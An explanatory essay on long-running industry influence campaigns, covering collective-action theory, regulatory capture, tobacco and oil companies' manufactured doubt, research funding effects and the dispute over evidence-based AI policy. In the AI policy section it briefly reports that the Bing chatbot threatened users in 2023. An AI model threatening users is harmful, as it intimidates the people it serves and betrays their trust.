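# Long-running industry influence campaigns over regulation and their lessons for AI

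## What a long-running influence campaign is

An influence campaign is organised, funded work over several years to change the policy climate, meaning the beliefs, legal doctrines, experts and default options that shape which rules seem reasonable to people in power. Companies, trade associations, foundations, unions and advocacy groups all run such campaigns. Some want looser rules, some want stricter ones, and others want rules that burden a rival. Sponsors aim beyond any single bill because a lawmaker who already thinks a rule is unreasonable doesn't need to be persuaded to vote against it.

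Tobacco manufacturers, who disputed the evidence that smoking causes disease, left the fullest record of such a campaign. Fossil-fuel companies fought limits on greenhouse gases. Lawyers, scholars and donors in the US conservative legal movement set out to change how judges read the law. Broadband providers resisted public networks and new duties, and cryptocurrency firms spent heavily on elections. In AI, developers, investors and safety advocates all pay for organised policy work. Most of this happened in the United States, where Congress passes federal statutes and each of the fifty states passes its own laws, which Congress can often override. Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) write detailed rules under powers Congress gave them. Federal courts can strike down laws that conflict with the Constitution, as well as agency rules that go beyond what the statute allows.

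### Four conditions

In a long-running influence campaign, someone sets aims, raises money and divides the work. The sponsors plan over years, so they fund work that takes years to have an effect, such as training young lawyers or building up a research programme. They try to shift the policy climate, where a success lasts beyond the current bill. They also use intermediaries, such as scholars, think tanks, law firms, public relations firms and citizens' groups, to carry part of the work to officials or the public. Intermediaries matter because people give a claim more weight when it comes from a professor or a neighbour than when it comes from a party with money at stake. An intermediary may be entirely open about who pays.

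Ordinary lobbying has a narrower target than an influence campaign. For example, a company's staff might meet a senator's aides to get one clause of a bill changed, and their work ends with the vote. Most influence campaigns include lobbying, and the difference between the two is one of degree.

Regulatory capture is a condition in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. A campaign is an attempt to influence regulation, and it can fail. Capture can also happen without a campaign, for instance when officials go easy on an industry because they expect to work for it later.

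Propaganda is mass persuasion through one-sided or manipulative messages. A campaign may use propaganda, but it may also consist of law review articles written in good faith for a few hundred judges and professors.

A spontaneous social movement begins when people act on a shared grievance without a sponsor or a plan. Many movements later acquire offices, staff and large donors, and some of them then meet all four conditions. The classification does not depend on the merit of the cause.

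### Why five firms can out-organise fifty million people

Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five firms $200 million and give each of 50 million people a benefit worth $30. The firms would lose $1 billion and the public would gain $1.5 billion, for a net gain of $500 million. Suppose also that either side can run a campaign for $50 million, and that each dollar spent raises that side's chance of getting its way by one fifty-millionth.

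| | Five firms | 50 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Stake of each member | $200 million | $30 |
| Stake of the whole group | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Expected return to the group on one dollar of campaigning | $20 | $30 |
| Expected return to the member who spends that dollar | $4 | $0.0000006 |

Campaigning is a better investment for the public as a group than for the firms. But a member of the public who counts only personal gain has no reason to give a dollar, while a single firm would profit even if it paid the entire $50 million.

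The economist Mancur Olson gave the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A benefit such as a favourable law goes to everyone in the group, including those who did nothing to win it. As a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, so it becomes less likely that any small subset will gain enough to pay for the effort. The cost of organising also rises. The five firms are what Olson called a "privileged" group, in which at least one member would gain even by paying the full cost. The 50 million people are a "latent" group, in which one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else. Even in a small group, each firm would rather the others paid, so Olson expected such groups to spend less than would suit them jointly, and their largest members to pay more than their share.

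Latent groups do sometimes organise, and Olson argued that they do so by offering "selective incentives", which reward individuals who take part or penalise those who don't. The American Farm Bureau Federation grew quickly while its members had priority access to government-paid farm advisers. After an agreement limited what the advisers could do for the organisation, membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933, even though the Farm Bureau was winning laws that farmers liked during those years. Farm incomes also collapsed in that period, so the decline is only suggestive evidence for Olson's explanation.

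By this argument, particular industries have a political advantage, and business in general has much less of one. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than twenty members. The National Association of Manufacturers, which claimed to speak for a far wider group, got about half its money from about 5 percent of its members and failed to stop many of the measures it opposed. Olson thought this explained why single industries won tariffs and tax loopholes while business as a whole could not hold back social-welfare laws or progressive taxes.

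*The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), by the sociologists Oliver and Marwell, challenges the theory by observing that the cost of winning a law does not rise with the number of people who benefit from it. Cleaning up pollution costs more when there are more polluters, but lobbying for a law that makes polluters pay does not. When the cost is fixed, a large group has an advantage because it is more likely to include someone willing and able to pay. If one person in a hundred fits that description, a group of ten has about a 10 percent chance of including one, a group of a hundred has about a 60 percent chance, and a group of a thousand is almost certain to. The average stake of $30 in the example may therefore be misleading, because a few of the 50 million people may have the money and conviction to fund the whole campaign themselves.

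Olson partly allowed for this. He wrote that groups whose members have very unequal stakes are more likely to act, and conceded that his theory offers little insight into philanthropic lobbies, whose supporters seek a benefit for other people. Trumbull (2012) goes further in *Strength in Numbers*, rejecting the common view that diffuse interests, such as those of consumers, are too weak to influence policy, and calling it a misreading. Olson's argument is best read as an account of who starts with the advantage. It gives good reason to expect the five firms to organise first and spend more, but it does not show that they will win.

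### Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation

In 1971 George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, used this imbalance to explain where regulation comes from. ProMarket (2021), the magazine of that university's Stigler Center, credits Olson with the premise that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers do. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* argues that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry can want four things from the state: money, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Limits on new competitors are often worth more than money, because without them newcomers would enter the industry and share the money.

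Stigler argues that politicians grant these favours because of how elections work. People vote rarely and on every issue at once, so someone who loses a few dollars to each of many favours has no reason to study any of them. The industry gains enough from its favour to pay attention, and it can offer a party both votes and money. A politician who refuses ten large industries will face well-funded efforts by all of them to elect someone more obliging.

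Stigler's best evidence came from the weight limits that every state set on trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana limited loads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across 48 states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads carried goods over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. Those factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler also studied when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, but he acknowledged that these results were "not robust" and that more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant.

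That is thin support for a claim about regulation in general, and a later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, has defended a milder form of the insight, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He argues that a rule can do some good for health or safety and still burden small competitors the most. The requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective is one example, since large firms can afford the trials more easily than small ones.

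### What a charge of capture has to prove

Readers soon attached the phrase "regulatory capture" to Stigler's article, although the phrase appears nowhere in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. They also adopted his method of deducing a law's purpose from its effects. Two Harvard scholars object that this is too loose a standard of proof. Almost any rule shifts money from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them, whatever the rule's purpose was.

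Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the consistent or repeated diversion of regulation from the public interest to the industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

- state what the public interest is in the case at hand, in a form that evidence or argument could refute;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
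- show that the industry acted with that aim, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Showing that an industry had a motive to influence regulation, or benefited from it, is not enough to establish that it ran an influence campaign. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would eventually come to share the railroads' views. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of regulatory capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one interested observer predicted.

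Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. When capture is weak, the industry reduces the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. When it is strong, the public would be better off without the rule or with a complete replacement. Capture can also reduce regulation, though Stigler had assumed it produces more. In what they call "corrosive capture", firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss think most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has been about this kind.

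The standard's proponents admit that it will miss some real cases, because firms seldom document an intention to harm the public. It also depends on a definition of the public interest. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that the definition could come from the aims of statutes that Congress passed, the President signed and the courts upheld. That approach gives no guidance where Congress has not yet legislated, as is usual with a new technology.

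Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is hard to apply to influence campaigns. They accept that a change in the intellectual climate can alter regulation, but they call it capture only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately brought it about for private gain. Intent may be easier to establish, since an organisation with budgets and plans leaves papers behind. Harm and causation are harder, because many things affect the climate of opinion at once. Allegations about AI often don't meet this test. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) relies on Olson and Stigler to argue against AI-specific statutes, on the ground that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them. The risk is real, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard this is a forecast of capture, much as Olney's letter was. Because capture can also be corrosive, the absence of a statute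 may be what an industry has worked for.

### Organised is not the same as deceptive

Whether a campaign is organised, whether it deceives anyone and whether it does harm are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. People who discover that a campaign had a plan and a budget often treat that as a scandal in itself, although it shows only that the campaign was organised.

An influence campaign can deceive the public without violating antitrust law, as the railroads' campaign against truckers showed. Around 1950, a group of eastern railroads hired a public relations firm, Carl Byoir & Associates, to turn the public and state governments against heavy trucks. The firm used what the trade called the third-party technique, preparing material at the railroads' expense and presenting it as the spontaneous opinion of independent citizens and civic groups. The governor of Pennsylvania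 vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier loads, and the truckers sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the railroads in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961). It held that the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, does not apply to attempts to influence the passage or enforcement of laws, even when the aim is to destroy a competitor and the method conceals who is speaking.

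The railroads' effort was clearly organised, and it deceived the public about its source. It is less clear whether it deceived them about trucks. The trial judge did not expressly find any particular statement false, but complained that the railroads took "a dramatic fragment of truth" and distorted it by emphasis and repetition. It is also unclear whether the campaign harmed the public, since heavy trucks do damage roads. The truckers had run their own publicity campaign using the third-party technique, but the trial judge excused them because their purpose was defensive. A definition based on the sponsor's motive would likewise count only the railroads' work as a campaign.

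### Three hard cases

A trade association is doing open advocacy if it only publishes its views, under a name that shows whom it represents. It is organised, and it may last for decades and hope to change how officials think, but it speaks for its members in its own voice, so it counts as the organisation and not as an intermediary. If it also pays university researchers, drafts model laws for think tanks to promote and finances lawsuits by others, it is running an influence campaign. It would still be running one if it disclosed every payment, though disclosure bears on whether the campaign is deceptive.

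A foundation that funds only scholars who already agree with it meets all four conditions if it does so for years in order to change policy. The scholars may be sincere, and the foundation may publish every grant. The funding can still have a large effect on a field, because it gives the favoured scholars more time, students and conferences than their opponents. The same is true whether the foundation wants fewer rules for AI or more. Carpenter and Moss likewise allow that unions or activists, as well as firms, can bend regulation to their own ends.

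The last case is a company that asks to be regulated. In 2004 and 2005 Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette maker, supported a bill to give the FDA authority over tobacco. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF 2005) reported that research by its faculty had concluded the company was pursuing regulation to improve its image. The company's market research had found that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. Supporting one bill is lobbying, but it would be part of an influence campaign if it belonged to a lasting effort to change how officials and the public saw the company, with outsiders carrying some of the message. Whether the bill was bad is a separate question. A firm may ask for a rule because it would hurt the firm's rivals or restore its reputation, and the public may still be safer with the rule.

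## Manufactured doubt about scientific evidence

Manufactured doubt is a paid effort to make a scientific question look more open than the sponsor knows it to be. Accusing a company of it requires evidence of what the company knew privately, what it told the public on the same question, and whether it paid to keep the dispute going. Private knowledge is usually the hardest to prove because the evidence is in files that outsiders rarely see.

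An honest sceptic may make the same public statements and even take industry money, but believes the question is open. De Camargo (2026), in *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, also distinguishes denialism from good-faith criticism by intent, and regards internal documents as the best proof of intent. A financial interest doesn't by itself disqualify a researcher's results.

Manufactured doubt can work without false statements. For example, a campaign can cast doubt on the link between smoking and lung cancer by pointing out that some non-smokers get the disease and that scientists always have more to learn about it, both of which are true. In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' publicity body, described the industry's strategy over nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch reproduces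 the memo from a federal court's opinion.

### The cigarette makers' crisis of 1953

In 1950 two research teams, Wynder and Graham in the United States and Doll and Hill in Britain, published comparisons of lung cancer patients with similar people who did not have the disease. Both concluded that smoking was an important factor. Doll and Hill kept their interviewers from knowing who had cancer, to prevent them from steering the answers. By late 1953 at least five such studies had appeared, and that December Wynder's team reported that cigarette tar caused tumours on the skin of mice. *Written Direct*, the historian Allan Brandt's 2004 testimony for the US government against the cigarette companies, describes how press coverage and falling sales and share prices then pushed the industry into crisis.

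On 14 December 1953 the heads of most of the large cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York with John Hill, whose public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, already worked for the steel and oil industries. The tobacco executives had avoided such meetings since a price-fixing conviction in 1939. Ten days later the firm's staff described the link between smoking and cancer as "a serious problem of public relations" in a memo quoted in PBS's *A Council of War*.

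The tobacco executives wanted a public information committee. Hill thought a campaign that merely called the harm from smoking unproven would look self-interested, so he proposed that the companies sponsor research instead. According to Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, Hill's firm also rejected advertising, personal attacks on researchers and blanket assurances of safety. Hill had his staff find scientists who already doubted that smoking was harmful. Many researchers had urged the industry to fund an independent body such as the American Cancer Society, but the companies chose a programme they could control.

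On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that Hill & Knowlton wrote and placed in 448 newspapers. In the text, which *TIRC Announced* reprints, the companies told readers that the authorities disagreed about the cause of lung cancer and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They promised to support research "into all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC). They also wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health."

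That last sentence is a claim about what the signatories believed, so its honesty depends on what they knew. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for the company. He cautiously concluded that clinical studies "tend to confirm" a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. His review shows that Reynolds had this information, but not that every signatory disbelieved what the advertisement said.

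The evidence of what the industry privately knew gets much stronger over the next five years. In 1956 Alan Rodgman, also at Reynolds, isolated a potent carcinogen from the smoke of ordinary Camel cigarettes. By 1959 he had identified about thirty related compounds in smoke, eight of which caused cancer in mouse skin. Outside the industry, a study group set up by four US health bodies concluded in 1957 that the evidence established "beyond reasonable doubt" that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. In 1958 the TIRC's chairman publicly repeated that the companies believed their products were not harmful.

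### What the Research Committee did

The TIRC's offices were in the Empire State Building, one floor below Hill & Knowlton's. Its executive director came from Hill & Knowlton and had no scientific background, and its chairman was the retired head of a cigarette company. Its scientific director, the biologist C. C. Little, called himself "an ultraconservative about cause and effect relationships". Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* records that in 1959 Little listed the committee's research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors.

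Over about forty years the companies spent more than $300 million on research through the committee and its successor. They publicised the amounts so that the lack of an answer would make the question seem hard. In private, staff at Liggett & Myers, a cigarette company that had stayed away from the Plaza meeting, wrote in 1958 that the committee's advisers supported "almost without exception" projects not directly related to smoking and lung cancer, and industry lawyers made much the same observation in 1963. The method had a forerunner in the sugar industry, which set up its own research foundation in 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director in 1954.

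The committee's other job was publicity. When newspapers covered a new finding, they typically also carried a TIRC statement calling it "merely" statistical or nothing new. It also sent doctors and dentists a periodical, *Tobacco and Health*, whose circulation eventually passed 500,000.

The sceptics the tobacco industry quoted included serious scientists. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that some inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, worried that studies of hospital patients and volunteers used distorted samples. These were reasonable objections, and other researchers answered them. Doll and Hill pointed out that an inherited trait could not explain why lung cancer had risen so steeply within a few decades.

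In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues gave a more general answer to the claim that a hidden trait, rather than smoking, caused smokers' lung cancer. Suppose that smokers get lung cancer ten times as often as non-smokers, and that a hidden trait accounts for the whole difference. Even if every smoker had the trait and no non-smoker did, it would have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by ten. If some smokers lacked the trait or some non-smokers had it, it would have to multiply the risk by more than ten, and nobody had found such a trait.

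Fisher and Berkson continued to criticise the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and both eventually became paid consultants to the tobacco industry. Brandt accepts that some of the scepticism was genuine but argues that the companies sustained and amplified it. A sincere scientist can therefore contribute to manufactured doubt, because whether doubt was manufactured depends on what the sponsor knew.

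The most quoted evidence of intent is a 1969 planning memo from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, which contains the line "Doubt is our product". Its writer reasoned that doubt was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, but conceded that the company could not claim cigarettes were good for health because it had no information to support that. The memo is direct evidence about one company, fifteen years into the campaign. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major companies had taken part in a conspiracy dating from the Plaza Hotel meeting (CNN Money, 2006). *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies still maintained as late as 1999 that the health hazards of smoking were unproven, although some of their own scientists privately disagreed.

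### Second-hand smoke

During the 1970s and 1980s, researchers published growing evidence that cigarette smoke also harms people nearby. In 1978 the polling firm Roper advised the Tobacco Institute that the long-run "antidote" was credible medical evidence that passive smoking is harmless. That advice could reflect an honest belief that such evidence existed. A Philip Morris plan from 1988 is harder to reconcile with such a belief. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* quotes notes of an industry meeting in London at which the company proposed teams of scientists in key countries, organised by a national coordinator and American lawyers, to "keep the controversy alive".

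Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany in 1970, and researchers there found that the smoke rising from a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. The company did not publish those studies, but the same research programme did publish a study that suggested a link between lung cancer and green tea.

In 1988 three cigarette makers founded the Center for Indoor Air Research. Between 1989 and 1993 it gave $11.2 million to projects reviewed by a board of scientific advisers, and 70 percent of those projects studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It gave another $4 million to projects reviewed by a board of tobacco executives. Almost two-thirds of these studied second-hand smoke, but most measured people's exposure to it rather than its effects on their health. Industry representatives and their witnesses used some of the results at government hearings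 to argue against smoking restrictions.

Tobacco companies also commissioned a reply to the most influential study on the subject, in which the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama linked second-hand smoke to lung cancer in 1981. The industry objected that some of the supposed non-smokers in such research really smoked, and it paid for a new study in Japan to support this objection. The law firm Covington & Burling managed the study. An industry consultant published it in 1995 as sole author, acknowledging the tobacco money but not mentioning the lawyers' role. One of the study's original Japanese investigators had kept the data and later showed that the published analysis left some of it out. Including all the data changed the conclusion.

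Some of the industry's criticism was correct, and the US Environmental Protection Agency revised its draft assessment of second-hand smoke in response. Bero thinks the report improved, but that the volume of industry comments probably delayed it.

### What the oil companies knew about warming

From 1989 until 2002, the Global Climate Coalition, a group of companies and trade associations mostly from the oil, coal, car and electricity industries, opposed mandatory cuts in greenhouse gases. In the early 1990s it told lawmakers and journalists that the role of greenhouse gases in climate change was "not well understood". *Industry Ignored Its Scientists on Climate* (Andrew Revkin, *New York Times*, 2009) revealed that the coalition's own technical advisers had written in a 1995 paper that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect, and the potential effect of human emissions on climate, was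 "well established and cannot be denied". The advisers also rejected the main contrarian theories, but the coalition cut that passage before circulating the paper.

This is strong evidence, but the advisers also thought that nobody could yet accurately predict the size or timing of the warming, so the coalition could honestly have stressed those uncertainties. And a former chairman of the coalition told Revkin that its leaders had been unaware of any gap between their campaign and their advisers' views.

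Exxon left a fuller record, because its scientists had made numerical forecasts. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, collects every known global warming projection that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. It compares them with the temperatures that followed and with projections by academic and government scientists. The paper compares warming both over time and for a given increase in greenhouse gases and other influences on climate. The second method keeps a wrong guess about future emissions from counting as a mistake about the climate.

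Depending on the test, 63 to 83 percent of the projections proved accurate. On average, the company's scientists expected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched the independent projections. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, in which 100 percent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than predicting no warming. The company's projections averaged 72 percent, while those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent. The company's scientists also correctly dismissed the idea of a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years.

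Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, told an oil industry congress in Beijing in 1997 that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. In 2000 the company ran a newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science".

Exxon's scientists agreed with outside scientists while its executives told the public that the basic question was open. This is better evidence of manufactured doubt than the accuracy of the company's forecasts, the study's most famous result, because nobody at Exxon in 1982 could know that a forecast would turn out to be correct. ExxonMobil rejects the accusation and says that its understanding developed along with everyone else's. Its scientists did publish some of this work in journals, so Exxon concealed less than Philip Morris had. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which has supported campaigns against the company, funded the study. That is a reason to check the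 calculations, which rest on documents and temperature records that other researchers can examine.

### Why doubt is enough

None of these sponsors had to convince anyone that its product was safe. Suppose an agency may ban a chemical only if it is at least 90 percent confident that the chemical causes harm, and a fair reading of the evidence would make it 95 percent confident. A campaign that lowers officials' confidence to 85 percent stops the ban, even though they still think harm is far more likely than not. If the law instead required the manufacturer to show with 90 percent confidence that the chemical is safe, the same campaign would raise confidence in its safety from 5 to 15 percent, still far below the threshold.

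US law puts that second burden on makers of new drugs, but in the 1950s it did not put it on cigarette makers. In September 1953 Joseph Garland, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote that the association between smoking and lung cancer was strong enough to count as proof in the everyday sense of the word. He had little doubt that the authorities would have acted quickly on similar evidence about a food contaminant that was not habit-forming and had no wealthy industry advertising it.

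Delaying a rule saves an industry money even if the rule eventually passes. If a rule would cost an industry $500 million a year, a $20 million campaign that postpones it by one year returns 25 times its cost. Delay is easy to justify on scientific grounds because researchers always have another question to ask, and officials find it easier to act when experts agree. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

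Green's "always" is too strong. Standards of evidence also protect the public from costly rules against harmless things, and a regulator who treated every request for data as stalling would make many mistakes.

### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. He wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had opposed the bill on similar grounds. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that lawmakers should wait until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems.

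In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that demands for more evidence before regulating can delay action on AI, as they did on tobacco and fossil fuels. They think the existing evidence is biased towards making AI look safe. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers focus more on harms that are easy to measure. A system can also work well for years before its first disaster, as the space shuttle Challenger did.

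Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how developers go about it. They accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen measures, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States had fully adopted one.

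To argue for the historical parallel, Casper and colleagues print three unattributed quotations and ask the reader to guess the source of each. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress on tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action and one from Lofgren's letter. The quotations sound alike, but an honest sceptic would use the same words, so the exercise is evidence only of what people said in public, not of what they privately knew. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of a single camp.

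The critics' main academic target is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors. They object that five of the seventeen had undisclosed ties to companies, among them a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI firms. A note was later added to the article's web page stating that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without details. Readers should have had that information, but the missing disclosures are not evidence that those authors privately believed the risks were greater than they wrote.

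Bommasani and co-authors want "highly committal" policies to meet a high standard of evidence, but they also want governments and researchers to produce more of it. Their article called for a model registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues found these suggestions too vague about what regulators should do. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), by a larger group that Bommasani led, was more specific. It argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, and recommended incentives for testing before release, more disclosure of safety practices, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which used tobacco and fossil fuels as cautionary examples in its case for transparency. In September 2025,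 California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The two sides now largely agree on measures of this kind. They still differ over how much evidence should come before binding limits on what companies may build or release, and over costs. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible", since at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for registration but less convincing for independent risk assessments, which cost more and would burden smaller firms most unless the rules exempted them.

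### What an accuser would have to show about an AI company

To show that an AI developer manufactured doubt, an investigator would need a dated internal record in which the people responsible for the company's public position accepted a finding about harm. The investigator would also need a public statement from about the same time that called the finding unsettled, and evidence that the company spent money to make it seem unsettled. The internal records could be unpublished safety tests, incident logs, studies of users' mental health or forecasts of job losses. For future harms, an investigator could compare a company's internal forecasts with its public ones, as Supran and colleagues did with Exxon.

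The closest parallel in AI comes from a December 2025 report in *Wired*. It said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible damage to the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for that reason. OpenAI replied that it had widened the scope of that research. Even if the report is right, selective publication alone doesn't amount to manufacturing doubt. An accuser would also have to identify a finding that the company accepted privately but disputed in public.

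The other disclosure concerns Meta's social networks, not its AI models. Court filings described by Reuters in November 2025 allege that Meta dropped a research project after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. One employee reportedly compared keeping quiet about the result to what tobacco companies had done. Meta says it stopped the work because the method was flawed. The claim comes from plaintiffs suing the company, but a case about AI would require this type of evidence.

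On catastrophic risk, however, leading AI companies have issued public warnings. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A company that issues such warnings and then lobbies against a safety bill may be inconsistent or self-serving, but it is not telling the public that the danger is doubtful. Casado's firm has been more sceptical of such risks and has a financial stake, but no published document shows that its partners privately believe otherwise.

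Groups that want stricter rules can also misuse evidence, by overstating it. A safety organisation would be manufacturing certainty if it privately thought the evidence for a danger was weak but paid to have it presented as settled. Proof would again have to come from its internal records.

Internal records of a product's dangers may never exist. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that warns employees against describing these dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could later show the document to a jury. A developer that follows this advice will have few records that contradict its public statements, whatever its staff believe. Mandatory risk assessments would require the company to write down what it had found before anyone accused it of hiding something.

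## Paying for research without buying its results

Even a company with nothing to hide can change what a scientific literature concludes by paying for some of the research. The funding effect is the tendency of industry-funded studies to reach conclusions that suit the funder. This pattern across many studies has several possible causes. A sponsor may have altered a report, a scientist may have leaned towards the sponsor without noticing, or the sponsor may have picked scientists who would have reached the same conclusion without the money. In the last case, called industrial selection, the sponsor shifts a field's findings by funding researchers whose honest methods already give welcome results.

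### How large the effect can be

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero asked why review articles on second-hand smoke disagreed, even though such articles summarise much the same studies. They traced the disagreement to ties with the tobacco industry. As *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer.

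*Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes. Among studies whose authors had no financial conflict of interest, 95.1 percent found potential harm, compared with 7.7 percent of studies funded by tobacco companies. The gap doesn't prove that anyone falsified a result. Researchers who compare vapour with cigarette smoke will probably report favourable results more often than those who compare it with clean air, and both comparisons are legitimate.

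According to *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, funding from drug, tobacco, food and chemical companies tilts results towards the sponsor even after analysts control for other biases in method. The framing of the research question can produce this tilt. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Even when run perfectly, such a trial does not test whether a rival's drug works better. The same article describes a study of research projects sponsored by the food industry, of which 40 percent concerned lack of physical activity and 10 percent concerned highly processed food.

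Some sponsors get involved in the writing itself. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes a tobacco-funded review whose conclusions about second-hand smoke changed, and argues that an academic's right to approve the final wording is weak protection against a sponsor's influence.

### Sugar and the 1971 dental research programme

Sugar producers tried to influence research by helping to choose its questions. By 1950 their research foundation acknowledged evidence that sugar contributed to tooth decay. In its annual report for that year, the foundation said it wanted to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reconstructs what the foundation did next from the papers of a chemist who advised it.

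In 1966 the National Institute of Dental Research, a US government body, began planning a programme to eradicate tooth decay within a decade. A scientist at the institute was developing an animal test that could compare how much decay different foods cause, which threatened sugar sales. The sugar industry's research foundation helped pay for work on an enzyme to break up dental plaque and a vaccine against decay, either of which would have let people go on eating sugar.

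The institute's steering committee met in October 1969 to discuss priorities. That same month the foundation convened its own expert panel, which included every member of the nine-person committee except Robert Fitzgerald, whose research had identified sucrose, or table sugar, as the biggest contributor to one type of cavity. The foundation then sent the institute a report on research priorities. The institute's 1971 call for proposals incorporated 78 percent of that report, and the borrowed lines made up 40 percent of the call's text on priorities. The call left out the test for comparing foods, although the institute's advisers had agreed at a March 1970 workshop that they needed a quick screening method.

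Enzyme mouth rinses later failed in human trials. Fluoride treatments and sealants did better. Tooth decay among children fell by more than 30 percent during the 1970s, but 64 percent of children still had it. The institute did not set out to develop a standard test for foods until 1977. Around that time, federal agencies proposed limits on advertising and selling foods that cause decay. The proposals failed largely because of industry lobbying, but the lack of a standard test also hurt them.

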